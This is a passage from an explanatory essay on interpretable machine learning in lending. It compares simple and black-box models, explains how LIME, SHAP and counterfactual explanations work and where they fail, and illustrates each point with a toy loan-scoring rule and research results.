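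The neighbours can still be informative. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL's neighbours were closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, two main risk factors, than the ordinary method's were. A doctor could judge whether the comparison was sensible. A refused borrower would find that harder, because her explanation would consist of other people's financial records, which the lender usually couldn't show her.

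Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, gives each applicant a formula instead. It fits one weighted sum to the whole dataset, then corrects the weights for each applicant using up to 400 past cases that the foundation model treats as similar to hers. On average it is 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2. An applicant could check the arithmetic of her score, but she couldn't use the formula to find out how a smaller debt would change it, because a smaller debt could change which cases count as similar, and so change the formula. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that an input with a weight of zero may still have influenced the result by affecting which cases were used.

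On ten datasets, the weighted sum that everyone shares was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the individual corrections raised this to 89.9%. The weighted sum was the only part that an applicant could have applied to other people.

### Images, text and speech

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that extremely complex networks now dominate both vision and language. She doesn't claim that simple models can match them on raw images or text. She explains the complex networks' advantage partly by the low noise in these problems. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a complex model can find much more in it than in a borrower's application.

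Simple models also work poorly when the inputs are raw images or sound. A colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which means much by itself. If a mole appears slightly further to the left, many of the numbers change but the diagnosis doesn't. No short list of rules about single pixels could account for such shifts. The same problem arises with recorded speech, which consists of thousands of measurements per second. A duty to use simulable models would therefore rule out systems like the cardiac arrest program, even though it outperformed human operators.

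A hospital could instead have a doctor record a few meaningful features, such as a mole's diameter and colour, and apply a scorecard to them. People could follow the scorecard, but it would miss anything the doctor hadn't recorded. If a neural network measured the features, that step would remain opaque.

These systems are still worth inspecting. Rudin describes a network for reading x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images. The word identified the type of x-ray machine and was not direct evidence about the patient's body, so the network might have failed at a hospital with different equipment.

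### What a percentage point means for applicants

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports accuracies on the income data of 81.5% for logistic regression, 85.1% for a decision tree and 86.9% for boosted trees. If a lender's models differed by the same amounts, then over 100,000 applications logistic regression would make 5,400 more errors than boosted trees, and the decision tree would make 1,800 more. Replacing a single TabICL model with the best version of KernelICL would add only 170 errors, but replacing it with the five-neighbour version would add 1,770.

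These totals treat all errors alike, although approving someone who defaults mainly hurts the lender and refusing someone who would have repaid mainly hurts the applicant. The lender also can't count its wrongful refusals directly, since people who don't get a loan have no chance to repay it.

A simple model's extra errors should be weighed against the errors that people would catch by reading it. The credit scorecard described earlier rates borrowers as safer when the date of their last credit check is missing. Suppose 3% of applicants have no date, and the fault causes the wrong decision for half of them. Correcting it would prevent 1,500 errors per 100,000 applicants, while losing a point of accuracy would add 1,000.

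Benchmarks miss many errors of this kind because their test cases usually come from the same records as their training cases. Such a test would not have revealed the pneumonia model's fault with asthma patients. Comparing models by test accuracy therefore understates the value of a readable model. It's hard to say by how much, since none of the benchmarks above measures how many faults people find by reading models.

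Rudin reports that in the New York project, interpreting the models helped her team correct the data and abandon false assumptions, which improved performance significantly, whereas changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%. However, a lender could use a simple model to find and correct problems in its data, then fit a black box to the corrected data, keeping most of the benefit without giving up accuracy. The risk is that the black box has also learned something harmful that the simple model didn't reveal, which is why the pneumonia team rejected its neural networks.

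Rudin points out that short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of COMPAS's 130-question forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms for a rule with three inputs. The difference in wrong decisions would be smaller, because a single mistake matters more when there are only three inputs.

Rudin proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. It would sacrifice almost no accuracy, but regulators would have to decide what counts as equal, and a tolerance of one percentage point would allow up to 1,000 extra errors per 100,000 decisions. The milder rule would only require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. That seems worth requiring,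 since it would show how much accuracy each black box adds. But a company that wants to keep its black box has little reason to search thoroughly for a good alternative. On the car data, it could truthfully report logistic regression's score of 0.358 and never try the decision tree that scores 0.932.

### The cost of explaining a model without replacing it

Requiring post hoc explanations doesn't reduce accuracy, because the lender keeps its model and every prediction stays the same. London's argument for putting accuracy first is therefore an objection to requiring simple models, but not to requiring explanations of complex ones.

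Post hoc explanations take computing time. In Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, the feature attribution method KernelSHAP took about 54 seconds per case to explain a model built on TabICLv2. At that rate, one machine would need about 62 days to explain 100,000 decisions. Faster methods took about 0.03 seconds per case, after one to two minutes of preparation for each dataset. Running these faster methods would be a small expense for most lenders.

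The duty can still reduce accuracy indirectly if the law accepts only faithful explanations and no method can produce them for the lender's model. The Dutch authority's draft guidance suggests this could apply to the most opaque models. If the differences in Eisenberg and colleagues' tests carried over to its own data, a lender that had to replace TabICLv2 with an EBM would make 1,400 to 5,100 more errors per 100,000 decisions.

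## Scoring how much each input contributed

LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools for finding out which inputs led a black box to refuse an applicant. Both run the black box on altered applications and return one number for each input, but LIME's numbers mean something different from SHAP's.

### LIME

LIME (2016) uses a weighted sum to approximate how the black box scores applications similar to one applicant's. It generates many variations on her application, runs each through the black box, and fits the sum to the resulting scores, usually counting the variations most like her application more heavily. The weights of the sum are the explanation. For the loan rule, they would be close to 0.5, 1 and −0.5, because the rule is already a weighted sum.

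When the black box isn't a weighted sum, the result depends on how far the variations spread. Suppose a model subtracts nothing for the first 10 thousand of debt and half a point for each thousand above that. For someone who owes 12 thousand, variations within 2 thousand of her debt give a weight of −0.5. Variations spread evenly from 2 to 22 thousand, all counted equally, give a weight of about −0.32, which is wrong at every level of debt. LIME also picks its variations at random, so a second run gives somewhat different numbers. In tests reported in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

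Even a perfectly accurate weight doesn't explain why this applicant was refused. The loan rule's weight on debt is −0.5 for everyone, including people who owe nothing. We have to compare her figures with someone else's to say what counted against her.

### Shapley values

SHAP makes that comparison using an idea that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. He wanted to divide a joint payoff fairly among players whose contributions depend on who else has already joined. In SHAP the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The program starts from a baseline, which can be one person or a whole population, and switches the inputs to the applicant's own values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. The order of the switches can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of input j is:

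φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j. The term v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. For example, if there are three inputs and j is income, income comes first in two of the six orders, so the fraction for the empty set is 1/3.

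For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, and the formula reduces to:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − baseline value)

When inputs interact, the score each one gets depends on the order in which they are added. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a hypothetical model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Whichever is added second gets all 4, so each gets 2 on average. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A letter giving the applicant two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries, although fixing either of the other two problems would remove 4. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check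 it.

One could instead rank inputs by the effect of changing each one alone, but this fails in other cases. If a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and both are, fixing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so both would be scored as having no effect.

SHAP's defenders rely on a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only Shapley's formula meets four conditions listed in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). The contributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. An input that never affects the output must get zero, and inputs that play the same role must get the same amount. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's contribution must be the sum of its contributions in those two. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, proved a version of the theorem for machine learning, and *Mathematically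 rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves the result again with some corrections.

But the theorem applies only after somebody has chosen a baseline and decided what v(S) means when some inputs are missing. Much of the disagreement about SHAP concerns these two choices.

The formula also takes a lot of computation because it needs v for every set of inputs. That means 8 sets for the loan rule but over a billion for a model with 30 inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of the sets, while TreeSHAP calculates them exactly and quickly for models made of decision trees.

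### The choice of baseline

The refused applicant has an income of 40, savings of 5 and a debt of 20, and scores 15. Her contributions depend on whom the lender compares her with:

| Baseline | Income | Savings | Debt | Total | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (income 50, savings 8, debt 15, score 25.5) | −5 | −3 | −2.5 | −10.5 | Income |
| Barely approved applicant (income 42, savings 9, debt 20, score 20) | −1 | −4 | 0 | −5 | Savings |
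| Zero for everything (score 0) | +20 | +5 | −10 | +15 | Debt |

All three rows are correct. The earlier statement that debt took 10 points off her score used the last baseline without saying so.

American lenders have to give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to choose them. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or those on which she scored furthest below the average for all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these. Changes to Regulation B in 2026 did not alter these passages, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

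So one lender could tell the applicant that her income was the main reason, another that it was her savings, and both could be following the commentary. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. With three inputs, a lender could avoid the problem by listing everything that counted against her, though debt would still appear on only one of the two lists. A lender whose model has dozens of inputs has to choose, since a letter has room for only about four reasons.

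Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the approval line. The letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and to show her where she fell short. Comparing her with someone who passed easily does this less well. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a procedure that allows a baseline near that line, but one of its illustrations uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

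This seems right, but it leaves open which barely approved person to compare the applicant with. Someone with her savings and debt but an income of 50 also scores exactly 20, and compared with that person, her only problem is income. If we instead compare her with someone who has her income and savings but a debt of 10, her only problem is debt.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how much the choice of comparison group affects the leading reason for a refusal. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen first at random and then by how closely the model's trees matched them to the applicant. Changing the selection method changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the fitted model with the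 formula that had generated the defaults, changed it for only about 7%.

One of their applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. Compared with the random group, the late payments added 1.87 to her log-odds of default and her use of credit subtracted 0.07. Everyone in the matched group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with this group, her use of credit added 1.14 and the late payments only 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

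Her second-biggest problem in the random comparison was the age of her credit file, even though her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulation deliberately treats younger files as safer among people who use much of their credit. A lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted, so her letter could just say "length of credit history", and she would probably conclude that hers was too short.

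### Filling in the missing inputs

If the baseline is one person, v(S) is easy to compute, because the program takes the missing inputs from that person. If the baseline is a whole population, the program averages over many possible values for the missing inputs, which it can choose in two ways. The conditional method takes them only from people who share the inputs in S. The interventional method draws them from everybody, which breaks any correlation with the inputs in S.

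Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that uses only one of two perfectly correlated inputs. In the case of the postcode lender, suppose half of all applicants live in rejected districts, and exactly those people have high debts. The model uses only the postcode and outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, so its average output is 0.5. Suppose we want to explain the output for a refused applicant.

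Under the conditional method, learning her postcode first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and learning her debt then adds nothing. But learning her debt first also raises it to 1, because everyone with a high debt lives in a rejected district. Averaging the two orders gives the postcode and the debt 0.25 each, even though the model does not use the debt.

Under the interventional method, setting her debt to "high" while drawing postcodes from the whole city leaves the expected output at 0.5. Debt therefore gets a score of 0, and the postcode gets the full 0.5.

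Lundberg and Lee's theory specified the conditional method, but their software approximated it by ignoring the correlations. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the correct method and that researchers who tried to improve on it made SHAP worse. Their reason is causal, since the interventional average equals the expected output after someone sets the inputs in S and leaves the rest alone.

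This is a causal fact about the model only. In the applicant's life, paying off debt from savings would change two inputs at once.

The main objection to the interventional method is that it can feed the model impossible applications. A credit record might include a balance, a limit and the percentage of the limit in use. If the program draws these separately, it may create an applicant who has a balance of zero and uses 90% of her limit. The model's output for such an applicant is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid these contradictions by switching all three fields together, but the result then can't show which of the three was the problem, and odd combinations across groups of fields can still occur.

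The conditional method largely avoids impossible combinations of inputs, and it is useful to someone who wants to know how informative each input is. But it is poorly suited to refusal letters in the United States, where a lender may name only factors that the system actually scored.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third method, which accounts for causal relations among the applicant's real circumstances. In this method, v(S) is the expected output if someone intervened to give a person the values in S and let the consequences follow. Suppose each extra thousand of income leads people to save an extra 0.1, and debt is unrelated to either. Relative to the average applicant, lowering income to 40 takes 5 points off the score directly. It also lowers expected savings from 8 to 7, which takes off another point. If income comes first, it gets −6, and the remaining drop in savings from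 7 to 5 gets −2. If savings come first, they get −3 and income gets −5, because intervening on savings doesn't change income. Averaging the two orders gives income −5.5 and savings −2.5, compared with −5 and −3 before.

The method also splits income's −5.5 into a direct part of −5 and an indirect part of −0.5 through savings, so it can show that some of what looked like a savings problem was an income problem. But somebody has to supply the causal relations, and the explanation will be wrong if the 0.1 is wrong. The lender's records can't establish these relations without further assumptions.

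### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that contributions can be worthless as advice on what to change, though people often read a negative contribution from debt as advice to owe less. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the baseline. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, then each input's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP is complete and linear, as is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the applicant. The theorem doesn't cover LIME.

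The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The input can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes she is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the applicant and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks qualify.

Suppose someone sees only one input's contribution and wants to know whether raising that input slightly would raise or lower the output. Under these assumptions, no method of inferring the answer from that number is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

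The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but give the same contribution. For example, suppose the baseline is a person who owes 10,000 and the applicant owes 20,000. In the first model, the score falls by half a point per thousand of debt, so her debt contributes −5. In the second model, the score falls by 2 points per thousand between 10,000 and 15,000, then rises by 1 point per thousand. Her debt again contributes −5, because the score falls by 10 and then rises by 5. If she repays a thousand, her score rises by half a point under the first model and falls by a point under the second.

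Both models could be additive, which would let a lender draw their curves. Anyone who saw the two debt curves would know what to do. SHAP loses this information when it reduces the curve to a single number.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases, since a theorem about the worst case may reveal little about the models that people actually train. For one family of very simple formulas with randomly chosen weights, the contribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, including one of credit applications. They tested whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method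 did well on images.

A better defence of SHAP is that it is meant to divide up the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, not to answer these questions, and −5 is correct for both models above. This defence works if a letter only has to name what counted against her, but not if it is also supposed to help her get approved next time.

For that purpose, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed input. A lender that wants to know what a debt of 19 would do can enter 19 and look at the score. Checking many possible changes takes more runs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a model was sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models like the loan rule, whose weights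 already show how changing an input affects the score.

### Why the methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same inputs differently. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues in which LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients frequently gave contradictory explanations on four real datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that the study compared six methods and found a median correlation below 0.5 between their rankings for the same prediction (1 would mean identical rankings).

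According to the survey, the methods measure different things, so it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct. The loan rule supports this. LIME gives savings the largest weight because an extra thousand of savings matters most. SHAP, with the average applicant as its baseline, gives income the largest contribution because income accounts for the largest share of the applicant's distance from the average.

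Part of the disagreement may still be noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested the effect of grouping people's ages into bands. When the grouping changed a prediction, SHAP's number for age tended to change too, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME the correlation was only about 0.10. This could be because LIME measures slopes, and a slope can stay the same while the whole output shifts. But LIME's random variation could also be hiding a real effect, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

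Regulators can't easily solve the problem by requiring the most faithful method, because tests of faithfulness also disagree. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight of them. One removes the inputs named in an explanation and checks whether the output changes. Another keeps only those inputs and checks whether the output stays the same. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and both are. An explanation that names only one of them passes the second test but fails the first, because the other problem still triggers the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for.

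*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist so that researchers who publish these scores also state the assumptions behind them. A much shorter version could help applicants who are refused credit. A letter could say "compared with people we narrowly approved, your savings counted most against you", which would cost the lender almost nothing and tell the applicant which comparison the lender had used. The commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose the comparison and doesn't require them to disclose it.

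## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the refused applicant the amount she needed to have saved, whereas a feature attribution can show only that her savings counted against her. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that counterfactual information may be enough. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a method that searches for the altered application closest to the real one that would get the result the applicant wanted.

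### Finding the nearest approved application

Let x be the applicant's data, x′ an altered version of it, f the model and y′ the score she needs. The method searches for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the altered application misses the target score. The distance d grows with the size of the changes, and λ sets how much missing the target matters compared with making changes.

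Suppose that only income can change in the loan rule and that d counts every 10 thousand as one unit. If λ is 0.1, the best x′ raises the applicant's income by 8 thousand and her score to 19. A larger raise would increase the distance by more than it reduced the squared term. The best raise is 9.8 thousand if λ is 1, for a score of 19.9, and 9.98 thousand if λ is 10, for a score of 19.99. The program therefore keeps increasing λ until the score is close enough to 20, and the lender can round the answer up to 10 thousand.

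The formula uses only the model's outputs, so a program can search for counterfactuals by trial and error without seeing inside the model. Wachter and colleagues used a faster search based on the model's gradients, which is easiest with access to the model's internals. The person who receives the explanation doesn't need that access. One of their test models was a neural network with 941 weights, and each explanation was a single sentence that mentioned none of them.

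### How the choice of distance picks the explanation

An applicant can't compare a change in income with a change in years of employment unless somebody sets an exchange rate between them. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. If the MAD is 10 thousand, about half of all applicants have incomes within 10 thousand of the median. A given change counts for less if the input varies a lot from person to person. A few millionaires hardly affect the MAD, although they could greatly increase the standard deviation.

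Suppose the MADs are 10 for income, 2 for savings and 8 for debt. Three single changes would each have brought the applicant's score to 20:

| Change | Distance in raw thousands | Distance divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Savings up by 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Debt down by 10 | 10 | 1.25 |

Measured in thousands, the smallest change is to savings, but after scaling it is to income. A second lender might use the same rule but have customers whose savings vary more, with an MAD of 6. The scaled distance for savings would then be 0.83, so this lender would tell the same applicant to save more. The two letters would differ only because the lenders have different customers.

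Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce explanations that alter few inputs. If the lender added up the squares of the raw changes instead, the nearest approved application would have 1.67 more income, 3.33 more savings and 1.67 less debt. These three changes are harder to remember and no easier to carry out.

Wachter and colleagues used a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. For each of five students, they searched for changes to these inputs that would have led to an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, the search using unscaled squared distances proposed a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. Grade averages cover a much smaller range than test scores, so even a huge change in grade average added little to the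 distance. When the search used absolute changes divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD), it left the grade average unchanged and proposed a test score of 34.9.

The same experiment showed that the network's predictions depended on race, because the nearest change for both black students included being white. The nearest change for the three white students didn't involve race, so a white student who saw only his own explanation would have had no sign that race mattered. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is therefore not evidence that race was irrelevant.

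### Why this outcome and not that one

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. He concludes that people ask why one thing (the fact) happened instead of another (the foil), even when they mention only the fact.

Whether an explanation is a good answer depends on the foil, the alternative that did not happen. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain turning it on equally well.

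Contrasts also make explanations shorter. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture as a beetle and not a spider. To explain why, it's enough to point out that the animal has six legs, without listing its other features. In the same way, one difference between a refused application and an approved one can explain the refusal.

However, the lender has to guess the foil, the alternative the applicant has in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes two questions: why one outcome occurred instead of another, and why two similar cases turned out differently. Suppose the applicant's neighbour has the same income and debt but savings of 12, and got the loan. If the applicant wants to know why the lender treated them differently, the answer is savings, even if the smallest change that would have got her own application approved is to income.

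Lenders also set interest rates, so "approved" can be too vague a foil. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, describes a borrower who would accept only a low rate. An explanation of how to qualify for a high-interest loan is little use to her, and she may not realise that a better rate was possible. The experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) suggest that people infer the foil from what the questioner probably expected. Language models behaved differently, so people may need to state the foil when they question a chatbot. A lender could ask applicants which result they wanted instead of inferring it.

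### Sparse, plausible, diverse and actionable changes

Later researchers have added requirements to Wachter and colleagues' method. One is that a counterfactual should be sparse, meaning that it changes few inputs. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, train a neural network to propose altered applications and penalise it for each input it changes, however small the change.

A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that it resembles real people's applications. FCx tests this with the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated the altered application is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. A factor near 1 is normal. If the neighbours are typically 1 unit from their own nearest neighbours but 4 units from the altered application, the factor is about 4, which suggests an outlier.

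People may want several different counterfactuals so they can choose between them. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and keep the different answers it finds. This can work for a complicated model, but for the loan rule every search would end at the same change to income. The lender would have to forbid changes to income and search again to find the option of reducing debt, then forbid changes to both income and debt to find an option that changes savings.

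Finally, the changes should be actionable, meaning that the person could make them. Markou and colleagues let experts write rules for this, and their program penalises proposals that break them. For example, a person's age can't go down, and anyone who gains a higher level of education must also get older.

Actionable counterfactuals make better advice, but they can hide grounds for a complaint. If the lender that refused the Finnish man had searched only for things he could change, he would not have learned that his sex and mother tongue counted against him. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations chosen for ease of change could conceal a decision that depended largely on race. A lender that limits its advice to actionable changes should therefore also search without that limit and disclose any result that involves a protected characteristic.

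The requirements can also conflict, since a plausible counterfactual is often further from the original input than the nearest one. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) tries to reduce this conflict by training the model itself to have plausible and actionable counterfactuals. The average distance fell on most datasets, which surprised the researchers. But searches with a fixed number of steps often became less likely to reach the desired outcome, and their success rate improved on only one dataset. The researchers note that allowing more or larger steps would raise it.

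### How hard it is to find the smallest change

Finding the nearest counterfactual is easy for some models, such as decision trees and weighted sums. With a decision tree, a program can take each endpoint that leads to approval, find the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reach it, and pick the smallest of these changes. A tree with 1,024 endpoints requires at most 1,024 such calculations.

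*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results showing that computing counterfactual explanations is NP-hard for common neural networks and for sums of many trees. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, there are over a trillion possible applications, and there may be no shortcut for searching them when the model is a sum of trees.

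Artelt and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee even a nearly optimal counterfactual for neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees, or models that predict from the most similar past cases. The result holds unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, which few computer scientists expect. For a model of size n, they rule out a guarantee that the value of Wachter and colleagues' formula will be within 2ⁿ times the lowest possible value, or even within 2 raised to any polynomial in n times that value. They prove this by building models that encode a logic puzzle, so a method that always found a good counterfactual quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

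These results matter to lenders that use boosted trees, but they concern the worst case, and a lender's model may be much easier to search than one that encodes a puzzle. The new proofs also assume yes-or-no inputs, and little is known about inputs that can take any value, such as income. Artelt and colleagues point out that practical search methods often find useful counterfactuals even when they miss the best one.

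One suggestion is to aim for a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the best one. Rerunning the model once can confirm that a given change would have changed the decision, but a lender may have no practical way to prove that no smaller change would have done so. A law could therefore reasonably require lenders to give changes that work, but a duty to give the smallest change would be impossible to enforce for many models.

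### Properties that cannot hold together

Some desirable properties conflict however much computing power is available. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine properties that a method might have and identify seven combinations that they prove no method can have. For example, a method cannot always give an answer while also naming only values that the applicant doesn't already have and guaranteeing that anyone with those values would get a different decision from hers.

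A small example shows why this is impossible. Suppose a lender approves people who have a large debt and a second job, or a small debt and no second job, and refuses everyone else. An applicant has a large debt and no second job. She would be approved if she either got a second job or reduced her debt. If she did both, the lender would refuse her again, so neither a second job nor a small debt guarantees approval.

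Nearly all existing methods produce the weakest of the five types of counterfactual that Amgoud and Cooper identify. This type holds only if the applicant's other details stay the same, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for everyone. For example, "Savings of 10 would have been enough" is true for the loan applicant, but someone with the same income, savings of 10 and a debt of 40 would score only 10.

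Amgoud and Cooper think another type of explanation suits people better when it exists. It names a fact about the applicant that would change the decision if it were different in any way. In the example with the second job, "you don't have a second job" is one. These explanations are short and don't need to list alternatives, but they often don't exist. There are none under the loan rule, because any of the applicant's figures could change slightly without bringing her score up to 20.

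### From altered data to advice

Even a correct counterfactual is only a statement about data. Barocas and colleagues identify several assumptions that people make when they treat it as advice.

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that each input corresponds to an action. But an applicant can't act directly on "income of 50". She could look for a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work more hours, which take different amounts of time. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If earning the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job, the advice about income is more useful.

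Counterfactual explanations also assume that people can change one input without changing the others. If the lender also counts length of employment, taking a better-paid job raises the applicant's income but resets her time in the job, so the stated increase may not be enough. If she stays and gets a raise, both increase, so a smaller raise might be enough. If the letter doesn't mention length of employment, she has no reason to think that changing jobs could hurt her application.

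Wachter and colleagues deliberately treated inputs as independent. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that people can also use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. The assumption is sensible for finding errors, since correcting a wrongly recorded debt doesn't affect the applicant's income or savings, but it is much less sensible when she wants to know what to do next.

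The third assumption is that distances mean the same thing for everyone. The MAD measures how much people differ from one another, not how hard it is for any of them to change. Earning another 10 thousand may be easy for someone whose employer offers overtime and impossible for someone caring for a sick parent. The change that would best help someone get a loan may also be bad for them overall. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a man who wants to move to a job with better health insurance. He would be unwise to stay where he is just because a lender values long employment.

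A lender could try to learn how hard each change would be for an applicant by gathering information about her health, family and plans. But Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in invading people's privacy to explain decisions to them, since one purpose of explanations is to give people more control over their lives. For a rule with three inputs, the lender could more simply list all three changes and let the applicant choose. This works less well for a model with dozens of inputs, because somebody still has to choose which changes to show.

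### Going further than the stated change

A counterfactual gives the decision only for the exact values it names. An applicant who learns that savings of 10 would have been enough will probably assume that 12 would be too. She is right under the loan rule, because extra savings always raise the score. But Barocas and colleagues describe a model that treats people with two to four years in their current job as good risks, but not those with five or more. Someone who is told that two years would have been enough, and who waits for five to be safe, could be refused again even if the lender hasn't retrained its model.

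Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, examine what people are likely to read into such advice. They imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she reapplies. Her plan assumes that a higher income won't hurt her application and that being two years older won't matter. She may also assume that the same advice applies to people much like her. These assumptions could all be false if the bank uses a complicated model, and she couldn't tell from the letter.

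Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach an explanation card saying how far the advice holds. Their sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit records, and it advises an applicant with no savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that:

- saving more than this is safe;
- the advice no longer holds if the applicant opens a checking account;
- changes in housing or other loans make no difference;
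- changes in other details, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, might alter the decision.

On the card, the same advice also applies to applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings. Few people would guess that opening a checking account can undo the benefit of opening a savings account.

Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual gives people reliable information about the model's behaviour, in a precise mathematical sense, if and only if it comes with a region in which it stays valid. The region can be too small to be useful, so the card has to include its size.

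The sample card may make finding the limits look easier than it usually is. A lender can read them off the branches of a single decision tree, but would probably need a much longer search for a sum of many trees. Günther and colleagues also leave the question of whether cards reduce misunderstandings to later user studies.

For the loan rule, a card would need one sentence: "Savings of 10 or more will be enough if your income is at least 40 and your debt is no more than 20." Without the conditions on income and debt, the applicant might borrow 5 thousand and put it in her savings account. She would then have the savings of 10 that the lender asked for, but her debt would be 25 and her score only 17.5.

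## Using causal models to say which actions would help

Borrowing money to build up savings fails because it changes two of the lender's inputs, savings and debt. Repaying debt out of savings fails for the same reason. It lowers the applicant's score from 15 to 12.5, even though less debt alone would raise it.

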